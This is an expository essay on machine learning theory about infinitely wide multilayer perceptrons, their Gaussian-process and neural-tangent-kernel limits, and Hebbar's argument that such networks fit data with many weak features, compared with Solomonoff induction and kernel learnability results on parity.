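# Infinitely wide multilayer perceptrons as an ensemble prior, and what this implies for generalisation

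## Background on wide networks and priors over functions

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network made of fully connected layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The units in the layers between input and output are called hidden neurons. The width of a hidden layer, N, is the number of neurons in it, and a feature is the function of the input that one hidden neuron computes. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, called the initialisation, and usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes how the error on them changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A trained network generalises if it is also right on inputs outside the training set.

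Many networks have far more weights than training examples, so it is puzzling that they generalise. Suppose each input is b = 4 bits and each label is +1 or −1, which gives 16 possible inputs. If the training set holds n = 10 of them, the labels of the other six are free, so 2⁶ = 64 functions fit the data perfectly, and a wide enough MLP can compute any of them. Training error gives no reason to prefer one of these functions to another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) describes the same puzzle at realistic scale. A large network can fit completely random labels, yet networks of that size predict well after training on real ones, so something besides fit must determine which function the network learns.

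### Random weights as a prior, and data as a filter

A network's prior over functions, which exists before training, may help explain why the network generalises. Each random draw of the weights determines a function, and the distribution of these functions over repeated draws is the prior. A prior over weights is hard to judge directly because a single weight in the middle of a network means nothing by itself. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) starts from the premise that the distribution over weights matters only through the distribution over functions that it implies.

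Training data turn the prior into a posterior. In the four-bit example, every function that gets one of the ten labels wrong drops to probability zero, and the 64 survivors keep their prior probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data), for each f that fits the data.

The denominator P(data) is the marginal likelihood, the prior probability that a random network fits the whole training set. A simple way to sample from this posterior is to draw random weights repeatedly until the network gets every training label right. This is far too slow for large n, but it shows that the relative odds of any two functions that fit the data are the same as they were under the prior. So if random networks are more likely to compute simple functions, this sampler is also more likely to return the simpler of the functions that fit the data. SGD is a different procedure, and whether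 it finds similar functions is an empirical question.

### Neal's limit for one hidden layer

For a finite network the prior over functions is a messy object. Neal showed that it becomes tractable as the hidden layer grows. Write the output of a network with one hidden layer, leaving out the output bias for the moment, as

f(x) = (1/√N) × [v₁φ(u₁(x)) + v₂φ(u₂(x)) + … + v_Nφ(u_N(x))].

Here uⱼ(x) is the weighted sum that enters neuron j, φ is the nonlinearity, and vⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output, with mean zero and variance σ². For a fixed input x, the N terms in the brackets are independent draws from one distribution, since each neuron has its own random weights. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to N, and the factor 1/√N cancels that growth. By the central limit theorem, f(x) therefore tends to a Gaussian random variable as N grows, for any φ that satisfies mild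 conditions.

The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_k) tend to a joint Gaussian distribution for any finite choice of inputs, and that is the definition of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one moving part, its kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = σ² × E[φ(u(x)) φ(u(x′))].

The expectation is over the random weights of a single neuron. The network's outputs at two inputs have a high covariance if a typical random neuron responds similarly to both. This covariance function alone determines which functions are more probable under the infinitely wide random network. Neal also concluded that if the prior has a sensible limit as width grows, a modeller need not keep the network small to avoid overfitting.

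The limit depends on assumptions about the weights, and these have drawbacks. The outputs of a network share hidden neurons, yet in the limit they become independent of each other, so evidence about one output carries no information about the rest. *On Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent and Possibly Heavy-Tailed Weights* (2025) lists this as a drawback of independent Gaussian weights, along with two more: the hidden layers do not come to represent important aspects of the data, and the weights of real trained networks show dependencies and heavy tails. Other priors over weights give different limits. For instance, if all the weights in a layer share one random scale, the limit is a Gaussian process when that scale is fixed, but a mixture of Gaussian processes overall.

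The factor 1/√N is also a choice. Dividing by N instead leads to the mean-field regime, in which features do change with the data. *Generalization and infinite width* stresses that different limits of the same architecture generalise differently.

### More layers, and the prediction formulas

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended Neal's argument to any depth by induction. Suppose the sums entering one hidden layer already follow a Gaussian process with a known kernel. The neurons of that layer are then independent copies of each other, the next layer adds up a great many of them, and the central limit theorem applies again. With weight variance σ² (divided by the width of the layer below) and bias variance β², the kernels follow a recursion:

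K₀(x, x′) = β² + σ² (x·x′)/b

Kₗ(x, x′) = β² + σ² E[φ(u) φ(u′)], with (u, u′) Gaussian with covariance Kₗ₋₁.

The kernel at the last layer is the NNGP kernel (for "neural network Gaussian process"). Each step needs only three numbers from the step before, Kₗ₋₁(x, x), Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′) and Kₗ₋₁(x, x′), so a computer can run the recursion without ever building a network. For the ReLU nonlinearity, φ(u) = max(0, u), the expectation has a closed form. If θ is the angle with cosine Kₗ₋₁(x, x′)/√(Kₗ₋₁(x, x) Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)), then

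Kₗ(x, x′) = β² + (σ²/2π) √(Kₗ₋₁(x, x) Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)) × [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

Conditioning a Gaussian process on data takes only linear algebra. Let **K** be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, **k** the list of kernel values between a new input z and each training input, **t** the list of training labels, and ε² the variance of any noise on the labels. The posterior at z is Gaussian, with

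mean = **k**ᵀ (**K** + ε²I)⁻¹ **t**

variance = K(z, z) − **k**ᵀ (**K** + ε²I)⁻¹ **k**.

These formulas treat the labels as numerical targets for the network's output. For a yes-or-no task, this is slightly stricter than guess and check, which requires only that the output have the right sign. Lee and colleagues accepted the difference because it makes the inference exact.

For example, suppose the inputs are b = 8 bits coded as ±1, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, σ² = 2, no biases and no label noise. Then K₁(x, x) = 2 for every input, and K₁ between two different inputs depends only on how many bits they differ in. If the training set is a single input x₁ with label +1, the posterior mean at z is K₁(z, x₁)/K₁(x₁, x₁). This is 0.79 if z differs from x₁ in one bit, 0.32 if they differ in four, and 0 if they differ in all eight. The posterior variance is 0 at x₁, 0.76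 if z differs in one bit, and 1.80 if it differs in four, which is close to the prior variance of 2.

Suppose a second training input, x₂, differs from x₁ in four bits and has label −1, and let z be an input one bit from x₁ and three bits from x₂. Adding x₂ to the training set lowers the mean at z from 0.79 to 0.49 and the variance from 0.76 to 0.67. The label of x₂ affects only the mean, because the variance formula does not contain **t**. The variance would have fallen by the same amount if the label had been +1. Labels never alter the kernel, so after n examples the posterior still uses the notion of similarity that the architecture supplied at the start.

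Adding layers changes the kernel but does not always improve it. In the same setting, two inputs that differ in half their bits have a correlation of 0 before the first hidden layer, 0.32 after it, 0.49 after a second and 0.60 after a third. Lee and colleagues note that for ReLU networks this continues until every pair of inputs is perfectly correlated, and the kernel no longer distinguishes between them. For tanh networks, the outcome depends on the variances of the weights and biases. As depth increases, a large bias variance makes all inputs highly correlated, while a large weight variance makes even similar inputs less correlated. The Gaussian process predicted best near the boundary between these two regimes.

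Lee and colleagues compared the infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process, with trained finite MLPs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On CIFAR-10 with 45,000 training images, the best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of test images correctly and the best trained ReLU network 53.1%. On MNIST with 50,000 training images, the figures were 98.8% and 98.6%. The accuracy of wider trained networks was closer to that of the Gaussian process. Similar accuracy does not prove that the two make the same predictions, and all the networks tested were fully connected, but the limit is clearly relevant to real networks of this kind.

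### Gradient descent at infinite width

So far nothing has been trained. Jacot and colleagues supplied the corresponding theory for gradient descent. Their central object is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which adds up, over all the weights w in the network, the product of the output's sensitivities at two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w).

Suppose a training step changes the weights so as to correct an error at x′. The same change of weights also moves the output at x, by an amount proportional to Θ(x, x′). In an ordinary network Θ depends on the random draw of the weights, and it shifts as training proceeds. Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications vanish as the hidden layers become infinitely wide: Θ converges to a fixed kernel at initialisation and keeps that value throughout training. (Their proof of the second part assumes a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU,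 though they doubt that the assumption is necessary.) In the notation used above, the limiting kernel obeys Θ₀ = K₀ and

Θₗ(x, x′) = Kₗ(x, x′) + Θₗ₋₁(x, x′) × σ² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)],

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The term Kₗ is the contribution of training the last layer, and the product is the contribution of training the layers below it.

With a fixed kernel, the course of training has an exact solution. For squared error, small steps and training to convergence, a network that starts as the random function f₀ ends as

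f(z) = f₀(z) + **Θ**(z, X) **Θ**(X, X)⁻¹ (**t** − f₀(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs. This is kernel regression: a prediction at z built from the training labels, weighted by similarity, plus a leftover from the random start. Averaged over starts, the f₀ terms cancel and only **Θ**(z, X) **Θ**(X, X)⁻¹ **t** remains, the posterior mean formula with Θ in place of K.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network can learn while its kernel stays fixed. As the network widens, the total distance the weight vector moves during training stays bounded, while the number of weights grows without limit. Each weight therefore changes by a vanishing amount, as does the activation of each hidden neuron, but together these changes produce a finite change in the output. This is the kernel regime, which many authors call lazy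 training.

The 2019 paper also shows how gradient descent relates to the Bayesian calculation in this regime. If only the last layer trains and the others are frozen, the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel, and networks trained from many random starts are distributed exactly as the posterior. If all layers train, the results still form a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. In the eight-bit example with a single training point, the average prediction one bit away is 0.68 with all layers trained and 0.79 under the posterior. Four bits away, the corresponding values are 0.16 and 0.32. Lee and colleagues checked the theory on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs closely followed the NTK formulas throughout training, and were similar to, but noticeably different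 from, the exact Bayesian answer.

### Solomonoff induction

Infinitely wide networks are often compared with Solomonoff induction, a very different ideal of learning. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and a program of length K bits has prior weight 2⁻ᴷ. As data come in, it discards every program whose output disagrees with them and predicts with a weighted vote of those that remain. No computer can carry this out, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an output. Solomonoff induction is appealing because it needs little data. If the correct program is K bits long, it starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, and all the other programs together start with at most 1. If each new yes-or-no example eliminates about half of the other programs' weight, the correct program dominates after roughly K examples. Typically, a few short programs remain,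 each of which accounts for all the data on its own.

### Three things that "ensemble" can mean

Vivek Hebbar's *Infinite width MLPs as an ensemble prior* contrasts the infinitely wide MLP with Solomonoff induction. By "ensemble", Hebbar means the neurons inside one network. The network's output is a weighted sum of features, none of which has to fit the data individually. In the eight-bit example, half of the ReLU neurons output zero at the training input x₁ and the rest output various positive numbers, but their weighted sum equals +1. An ensemble prior, in Hebbar's sense, is a preference for sums of many simple features.

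In Bayesian statistics, the ensemble is instead a distribution over whole networks. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* describes Bayesian prediction as averaging the outputs of many networks with weights sampled from the posterior. When the labels carry no noise, each of these networks fits the training set by itself. In the example, every network in the posterior outputs exactly +1 at x₁, but their outputs differ elsewhere. At four bits' distance, the outputs have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 1.34.

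These two senses are easy to confuse because at infinite width they can produce the same curve. The posterior mean, **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**t**, is also the function that a single network learns if its output weights start at zero and only they are trained. This function is the weighted sum of random features that fits the labels with the smallest sum of squared weights. We therefore cannot tell from the mean prediction alone whether the learner is choosing among networks that each fit the data or combining neurons that individually do not.

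Finally, engineers use "deep ensemble" for an average of separately trained networks, each started from its own random weights. Here too, every member fits the training data, but it is produced by gradient descent rather than by conditioning on the data. Gerken (2024) points out that the NTK formula for the mean prediction is the average of an infinitely large deep ensemble. However, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the finding that a standard deep ensemble trained on squared error cannot be interpreted as a Gaussian process posterior, even at infinite width, and propose a change to the training that makes this interpretation possible. In the eight-bit example, at a distance of four bits, the trained networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 1.36, close to the posterior's 1.34, but their mean is 0.16, half the posterior's.

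## The case that very wide networks fit data with a mixture of weak features

The output of an infinitely wide MLP is a weighted sum of random features, a few of which may already compute the right answer. *Infinite width MLPs as an ensemble prior* (Vivek Hebbar, 12 May 2023) argues that a trained network hardly uses these few until the training set is very large. With less data, the network fits the labels with a broad mixture of features, most of which correlate with the labels only weakly and by accident. The number of examples needed for the right features to take over grows exponentially with their complexity.

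### Regression on frozen features

Hebbar assumes the standard initialisation, in which the typical size of a weight is proportional to 1/√(number of inputs to the neuron). This keeps activations at roughly the same scale from layer to layer. Hebbar argues that at infinite width this initialisation also makes the gradients in the early layers infinitely smaller than those in the last layer, so that only the last layer's weights change. This is a simplification, because the lower layers also contribute to the tangent kernel.

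In the kernel regime, however, the features stay fixed. According to the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, training changes the sum entering each hidden neuron by an amount proportional to only 1/√N.

With frozen features, training the last layer is a linear regression:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_N f_N(x),

where fᵢ is the feature that neuron i computes and only the weights wᵢ can change. Of the many choices of weights that fit the labels exactly, gradient descent from zero converges, as noted earlier, to the one with the smallest sum of squares. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, rely on the same standard result. It holds because each training step changes wᵢ by a sum, over the training examples, of the current error times the feature's output on that example. Such steps never add a combination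 of weights that leaves all the training outputs unchanged, so the final solution carries no superfluous weight.

In a deep network, each last-layer neuron is the output of a random network one layer shallower. Some of these neurons may therefore compute quite sophisticated functions before any training. Hebbar asks whether they contribute much to the regression's fit.

### The toy model

Hebbar's toy model has only two kinds of features, whereas real features are useful to many different degrees. The model has n training examples, each labelled +1 or −1, and **t** is the list of labels. A share p of the N features are "perfect", meaning they output the correct label on every training example. Each of the others outputs +1 or −1 on each input by a fair coin flip. The perfect features could fit the data alone, and so could the random ones if at least n of them are linearly independent.

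Let **f**ᵢ be the list of feature i's outputs on the training set. Minimising the sum of squared weights, subject to fitting every label, gives weights of the form wᵢ = **f**ᵢ·**a**, where **a** is a list of n numbers that is the same for all features. Substituting this into the requirement that the weighted features add up to **t** gives

**K a** = **t**, with **K** = **f**₁**f**₁ᵀ + **f**₂**f**₂ᵀ + … + **f**_N **f**_Nᵀ.

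**K** is the kernel matrix on the training set. The perfect features contribute pN**tt**ᵀ to it. Each random feature adds 1 to every diagonal entry and a random +1 or −1 to every other entry. The diagonal therefore grows in proportion to N, while the other entries grow only like √N. For large N this leaves

**K** ≈ N[p**tt**ᵀ + (1 − p)I].

Multiplying **t** by this matrix gives **t** again, scaled by N(pn + 1 − p), because **t**ᵀ**t** = n. So **a** is **t** divided by that number, and

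wᵢ = (**f**ᵢ·**t**) / [N(pn + 1 − p)].

Each weight is proportional to the feature's overlap with the labels, which is the number of labels it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. A perfect feature has an overlap of n, and a random one typically has an overlap of about +√n or −√n. Adding up the pN perfect features gives their share of the output on every training example:

share = pn / (pn + 1 − p).

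The random features supply the rest. Hebbar reaches the same proportions by splitting each feature into parts parallel and perpendicular to the label vector, and assumes without proof that the perpendicular parts cancel as N grows. The kernel calculation justifies this assumption, since the off-diagonal entries become negligible relative to the diagonal.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) obtains the same fraction for linear regression when the training inputs share one informative direction and are otherwise orthogonal to each other. In Hebbar's model, the perfect features correspond to the informative direction, and the random features correspond to the orthogonal components.

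The regression uses random features even when perfect ones are available because a sum of squares penalises concentrating the weight on a few features. Suppose p = 1/1,024 and n = 100. Fitting the labels with the perfect features alone requires a weight of 1/(pN) on each, which makes the sum of squares 1,024/N. Fitting them with the random features alone gives a sum of only about 100/N, because the weight is spread over many more features. The best combination of the two gives 91/N. As n grows, the sum for perfect features alone stays at 1,024/N, since one function accounts for every label, while the sum for random features alone grows in proportion to n, because they have to match each new label by chance.

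### How many examples the perfect features need

Hebbar defines the complexity of a feature as C = −log₂ p, so that p = 2⁻ᶜ. The share then becomes n / (n + 2ᶜ − 1). For C = 10, one feature in 1,024 is perfect, and the model gives these values:

| Training examples, n | Share of the fit from perfect features | Squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 0.25 |
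| 10,000 | 91% | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.0001 |

(The derivation of the last column comes below.)

The halfway point is n = 2ᶜ − 1, or 1,023 examples here. A perfect feature's overlap with the labels is √n times that of a typical random feature, so its weight is √n times as large. Each unit of that weight also moves the outputs √n times as far towards the labels, so the average perfect feature contributes n times as much to the fit as the average random one. There are 1,023 random features for every perfect one, so the two groups contribute equally when n = 1,023.

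Each additional bit of complexity doubles the number of examples needed to reach the halfway point, which is about a million at C = 20 and about 1.1 trillion at C = 40. Hebbar therefore estimates that even a trillion examples would only bring in features of about 40 bits. The transition spans a fairly narrow range of complexity. With a trillion examples, perfect features would supply 99.9% of the fit if their complexity were 30 bits, and less than 0.1% if it were 50 bits. Hebbar considers this a harsh limit and expects such a network to generalise poorly on interesting tasks.

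### The contrast with Solomonoff induction

Hebbar compares this with Solomonoff induction, whose data requirement grows only in proportion to program length. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a general result that makes this precise. Suppose a learner assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the actual label. If the learner is a weighted mixture of predictors, its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any one predictor in the mixture by at most −log₂ of that predictor's initial weight.

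A correct program that predicts with certainty has no loss. If it is K bits long and starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, the mixture's total loss is at most K bits, however long the sequence. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it assigns the correct label a probability of one half or less, so it can make at most K such mistakes. For K = 10, that is at most 10 mistakes, whereas perfect features of 10 bits need 1,023 examples to supply half of the fit. For K = 40, the figures are at most 40 mistakes and 1.1 trillion examples.

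The guarantee also holds when the data are random. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the total squared distance between Solomonoff's predicted probabilities and the true ones is bounded by the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, the length of the shortest program that describes it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that for deterministic data, the probability given to a wrong symbol at step t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

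The comparison is between rates of growth, since K and C measure different things. K depends on the choice of universal computer, and Sterkenburg notes that two choices can give complexities for the same sequence that differ by any amount. C depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. A function could have a short program and still be extremely rare among random neurons. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so any computable method falls short of it. Hebbar's claim adds that the shortfall for wide networks is exponential.

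### What the toy model predicts on new inputs

The share describes how the network fits its training labels, all of which it gets right. To find out how it generalises, we need its output at a new input z. Suppose the perfect features are also correct at z, and each random feature produces a fresh coin flip there. The perfect features together then output the correct label multiplied by their share. The weights on the random features reflect accidents of the training set, which have nothing to do with their values at z. Their sum therefore has mean zero, and its variance is

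(1 − p)n / [N(pn + 1 − p)²].

This goes to zero as N grows. In the limit, the random features cancel and

f(z) = [pn / (pn + 1 − p)] × (correct label at z).

For C = 10 and n = 100, the output is +0.09 where it should be +1 and −0.09 where it should be −1. The squared error is (1 − share)², or 0.83, little better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. But the sign is right on every new input, so the network makes no errors on a yes-or-no task if we use only the sign. This is true even after a single training example, when the output is the correct label divided by 1,024.

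This consequence weakens the argument, and Hebbar does not discuss it. If the perfect features have a small share, the squared error is large, but the classifications can still be correct.

Muthukumar and colleagues found the same split between the two kinds of error in a broader class of linear models. They define "survival" as the fraction of the true signal that remains after fitting, and "contamination" as the standard deviation of the false features' contribution on new inputs. A small squared error requires survival near 1 and contamination near 0, but accurate classification requires only that contamination be small relative to survival.

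In one of their examples, each of n training points has n^1.5 Gaussian features, and the target depends on a group of √n features that have a larger variance than the rest. If the ratio of the larger variance to the smaller grows faster than √n, the squared error and the classification error both go to zero as n grows. If it grows more slowly than √n but faster than n^0.25, the classification error still goes to zero, but the squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. If it grows more slowly than n^0.25, classification is no better than chance.

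At finite width the random features do not cancel completely. For C = 10 and n = 100, the toy network would misclassify about 16% of new inputs at N = 10,000 and about 0.1% at N = 100,000. So extra width improves classification in this model, even though the share of the perfect features does not change.

Multiplying the network's outputs by 11.2 would restore the correct size on new inputs at n = 100, but would make the outputs on the training examples 11.2 times too large. Ranade and Sahai call this trade-off "benign misfitting". In one of their examples, which corresponds to about 50,000 features of which one in 501 is perfect, an exact fit needs 500 examples to bring the squared error down to 0.25, while the best rescaled predictor needs about 15. They also prove that one pass of SGD with a suitably large learning rate comes within a logarithmic factor of the best predictor of this kind.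 Part of the slow learning in Hebbar's model therefore comes from training until the labels fit exactly.

The correct signs depend heavily on two of the model's assumptions. One is that the output weights start at zero. Hebbar acknowledges that standard training starts from a random point, but leaves the resulting offset out of the model. The offset disappears on the training examples but remains on new inputs. If the untrained network's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, an offset of about that size is much larger than an output of 0.09, and a single network gets the sign right only about 54% of the time at n = 100. Averaging many networks with different starts removes the offset and recovers the correct sign.

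The toy model also assumes that the random features are coin flips, unrelated from one input to the next. Actual neurons respond similarly to similar inputs, so their errors do not cancel. In the eight-bit example from the background section, a ReLU network trained on one input with label +1 predicts +0.79 at every input one bit away, whatever the target function is. If the target is parity, which changes sign whenever one bit flips, all of these predictions have the wrong sign. The network does generalise poorly on functions like this, as Hebbar expects, but because its features respond similarly to similar inputs, which the toy model leaves out.

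### Experiments on four data points

Hebbar also trained MLPs of different widths on datasets of four points in a two-dimensional input space, and plotted the function each network learned. Narrow networks produced many different functions from run to run, each fairly simple and jagged. Wider networks produced smoother functions that varied less between runs and approached a single, very smooth limit. Hebbar judges that this limiting function has a much higher circuit complexity than the jagged ones, because building it takes a large ensemble of features.

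These plots are consistent with a wide network being a blend of many features, and with Hebbar's expectation that such a network tends towards smooth functions unless the training data meet certain conditions. They do not test the exponential data requirement, which would take a target function of known complexity, training sets of increasing size and a measurement of error on new inputs. With only four points and no specified target, there are no correct values for the rest of the plane, so the smooth solution cannot be measured as worse than the jagged ones.

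Infinite width also does not guarantee this agreement between runs, because the offset from the random start does not vanish as the network widens. Runs will look alike only if the starting function is small compared with the labels, or if its effect is small in the region plotted.

### What Hebbar leaves open

Hebbar presents the result mainly as a mathematical curiosity and an interesting prior, and thinks different initialisations or regularisers would probably fix the problem. The post also notes that the weakness of the standard initialisation at infinite width already seemed well known in tangent kernel research. Later work supports Hebbar's expectation about initialisation, as *Generalization and infinite width* reports that mean-field scaling can avoid the exponential data requirement.

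The effect of regularisation depends on the penalty. Hebbar intends the analysis to cover training both without a penalty and with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights. The kernel calculation supports this, because an L2 penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of **K**, which shrinks the contributions of the perfect and random features without changing their ratio. It also makes the outputs on new inputs even smaller. In Ranade and Sahai's model, when the informative direction is strong, the L2 penalty that minimises error on new inputs is negative.

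Hebbar guesses that an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, would behave very differently. We can check this in the toy model, where every feature outputs +1 or −1. The absolute weights must add up to at least 1 for the output to reach a label. They add up to exactly 1 only if each feature in use matches all n labels, or gets them all wrong and has a negative weight. The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm therefore uses no weakly correlated features.

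A few random features still match the data by luck, but each does so with probability only 2¹⁻ⁿ. For C = 10, the perfect features outnumber the lucky ones from n = 11, whereas under the L2 solution it takes 1,023 examples for them to supply half of the fit. The number of examples needed now grows in proportion to C, as it does with program length in Solomonoff induction. This supports the guess within the toy model, although the L1 norm does not determine how the weight is divided among the features that match. The result also does not apply to ordinary gradient descent from zero, which finds the L2 solution.

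Hebbar acknowledges that the definition of complexity, C = −log₂ p, is a stipulation, chosen as a natural way to relate complexity to probability, and that the exponential form of the result is a tautology once we accept it. The toy model shows that perfect features dominate when n exceeds about 1/p. Whether this makes complex functions exponentially hard to learn depends on how quickly p falls as functions become more complex by some independent measure, such as the size of the smallest circuit that computes them.

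An exponential fall in p is plausible in simple cases. If a neuron computes a function only when m independent random choices are all right, each with probability one half, then p = 2⁻ᵐ. But many different settings of the weights can compute the same function, which makes p larger. Hebbar does not estimate p for any particular function. For ReLU neurons, whose outputs vary continuously, the probability of matching a list of +1 and −1 labels exactly is zero. Applying the model to them would require a rule for how close a match has to be, and C would depend on that rule.

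## What exact kernel theory confirms and corrects

Hebbar's argument uses two claims that exact results about wide networks can test. The first, that only the last layer learns, is true only in special cases, but the argument holds without it. The second, that a learner with fixed features needs exponentially more data as its target becomes more complex, is true of parities. For parities, even the signs of the predictions stay unreliable until the training set is large, whereas the toy model gets the signs right from the first example.

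### Which layers learn at infinite width

The early layers matter as much as the last in the tangent kernel, although Hebbar ignores them because their gradients vanish. Under the standard initialisation, that reason holds only for individual weights. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is a neuron's activation, whose typical size does not depend on the width N. The derivative with respect to a weight between two hidden layers is smaller by a factor of about √N. The tangent kernel sums products of two such derivatives over all the weights, so the N² weights between two hidden layers, with terms of size about 1/N, contribute about as much in total as the N last-layer weights, with terms of size about 1.

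The number of inputs does not grow with the width, so the first layer has only bN weights, and its total contribution is of order b, which is negligible next to N. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, show that if all weights share one learning rate in this set-up, the first layer and the biases do not train in the limit. Hebbar's premise is therefore exact in a network with one hidden layer, where only the last layer is left to train, and at any depth if the engineer freezes everything below the last layer.

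Most theoretical work uses the "NTK parameterisation" instead. Each weight is a standard Gaussian number multiplied by σ/√(number of inputs to the neuron), and training adjusts the Gaussian number. The random functions are the same as before, but the gradients are different, and the first layer now contributes to Θ too. With ReLU neurons, σ² = 2 and no biases, the recursion for Θ gives every layer an equal share of Θ(x, x). The last layer therefore contributes half of Θ(x, x) in a network with one hidden layer and a quarter with three, compared with 100% and one third under the standard initialisation with a single learning rate.

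The features stay fixed in both versions. According to *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020), the tangent kernel of a standard network diverges as the width grows, so the learning rate must shrink to compensate. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the outputs stay finite only if the rate falls at least as fast as 1/N, which puts the network in the kernel regime.

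The premise can therefore be made more general. As Lee and colleagues noted in 2019, a very wide network is a linear regression whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to every weight. Hebbar's frozen neurons are the features for the last-layer weights. The other layers add more features, but these are also fixed, which is all the toy model requires.

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) dispute the claim that this regime lacks feature learning. In their experiments, the change in each hidden activation vanished as width grew, but the norm of the changes across a layer did not. Both can hold because, in a layer of N neurons, the squares of N changes of size 1/√N sum to a constant. However, the norm of the activations is about √N, so the relative change still goes to zero. The kernel, which is an average over neurons, also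 stops changing. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, Lee and colleagues found that the relative change in the tangent kernel during training fell roughly in proportion to 1/N. The limits on learning described below require only that the kernel stay fixed.

### Eigenfunctions and learnability

The exact theory replaces the toy model's perfect and random features with the kernel's eigenfunctions. Take any function g of the input and average K(x, x′)g(x′) over all inputs x′. The result is a new function of x. If it equals g multiplied by a number λ, then g is an eigenfunction of the kernel and λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with each other, and sums of them can represent any function on a finite set of inputs. Scaled so that each has an average square of 1, they give

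K(x, x′) = λ₁ψ₁(x)ψ₁(x′) + λ₂ψ₂(x)ψ₂(x′) + …

The eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel also describe the prior. A random infinitely wide network computes a sum of these eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian coefficients, and the i-th coefficient has variance equal to the i-th eigenvalue, λᵢ.

For a fully connected network whose inputs are b bits coded as ±1, the eigenfunctions are the 2ᵇ parities, one for each subset of the bits, including a constant function for the empty subset. The eigenvalue depends only on the size of the subset. In the eight-bit example with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the constant function accounts for 34% of the prior variance, each of the eight single bits for 6.25%, and each of the 28 two-bit parities for about 0.5%. All the other parities together account for little more than 1%.

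Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure how well a kernel learns a function by its "learnability". Label n training examples with a target function scaled to an average square of 1, and fit them by kernel regression. Then multiply the prediction by the target at every input, and average over inputs and training sets. For an eigenfunction, the result is 0 without data and approaches 1 as the regression learns the function. The expected squared error is at least (1 − learnability)². To a good approximation, the learnability of eigenfunction i is

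Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where τ is the same for every eigenfunction and falls as n grows. An eigenfunction is mostly learned once τ drops below its eigenvalue.

Hebbar's formula for the share of the perfect features is a special case of the formula above. Suppose one eigenfunction has eigenvalue p, and the remaining 1 − p is spread over so many others that the regression learns almost nothing of each. For large n, τ is then close to (1 − p)/n, and the formula becomes pn/(pn + 1 − p).

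### The conservation law

Simon and colleagues also prove that when kernel regression fits every label, the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated functions add up to exactly n. With a penalty on the fit, they add up to less than n.

The reason is easy to see when the number of possible inputs is finite. The prediction at each input is a weighted sum of the target's values at the training inputs. The sum of the learnabilities equals the sum, over all inputs, of the weight that the prediction at each input places on the target's value at that same input. This weight is 1 at each of the n training inputs, because the regression reproduces the label, and 0 at every other input, because the target's value there is not in the data, so the total is n.

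Each training example thus adds one unit to the total learnability, and the kernel determines only how that total is divided among functions. Improving the kernel for one function necessarily makes it worse for some others. Simon and colleagues checked this on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities added up to the number of training examples, n, exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide trained networks. On other tasks, including two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, their formulas closely matched the results of trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons.

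### Parity on three of thirty bits

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes the parity problem as a light bulb controlled by a few of the switches on a panel. Flipping any one of these switches toggles the light, whatever the positions of the others. The learner sees random settings of all the switches and has to find the ones that matter. If three switches matter, for example, any one or two of them are uncorrelated with the light, so the examples look like noise until the learner has identified all three.

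With 30 switches there are 4,060 possible sets of three, so specifying one takes about 12 bits of information. A fully connected kernel depends only on how many switches differ between two inputs, so renumbering the switches leaves it unchanged. The parities of all 4,060 sets therefore have the same eigenvalue and the same expected learnability. Their learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of training examples, so each is at most n/4,060. With 100 examples that limit is about 2.5%, and reaching 50% takes at least 2,030 examples.

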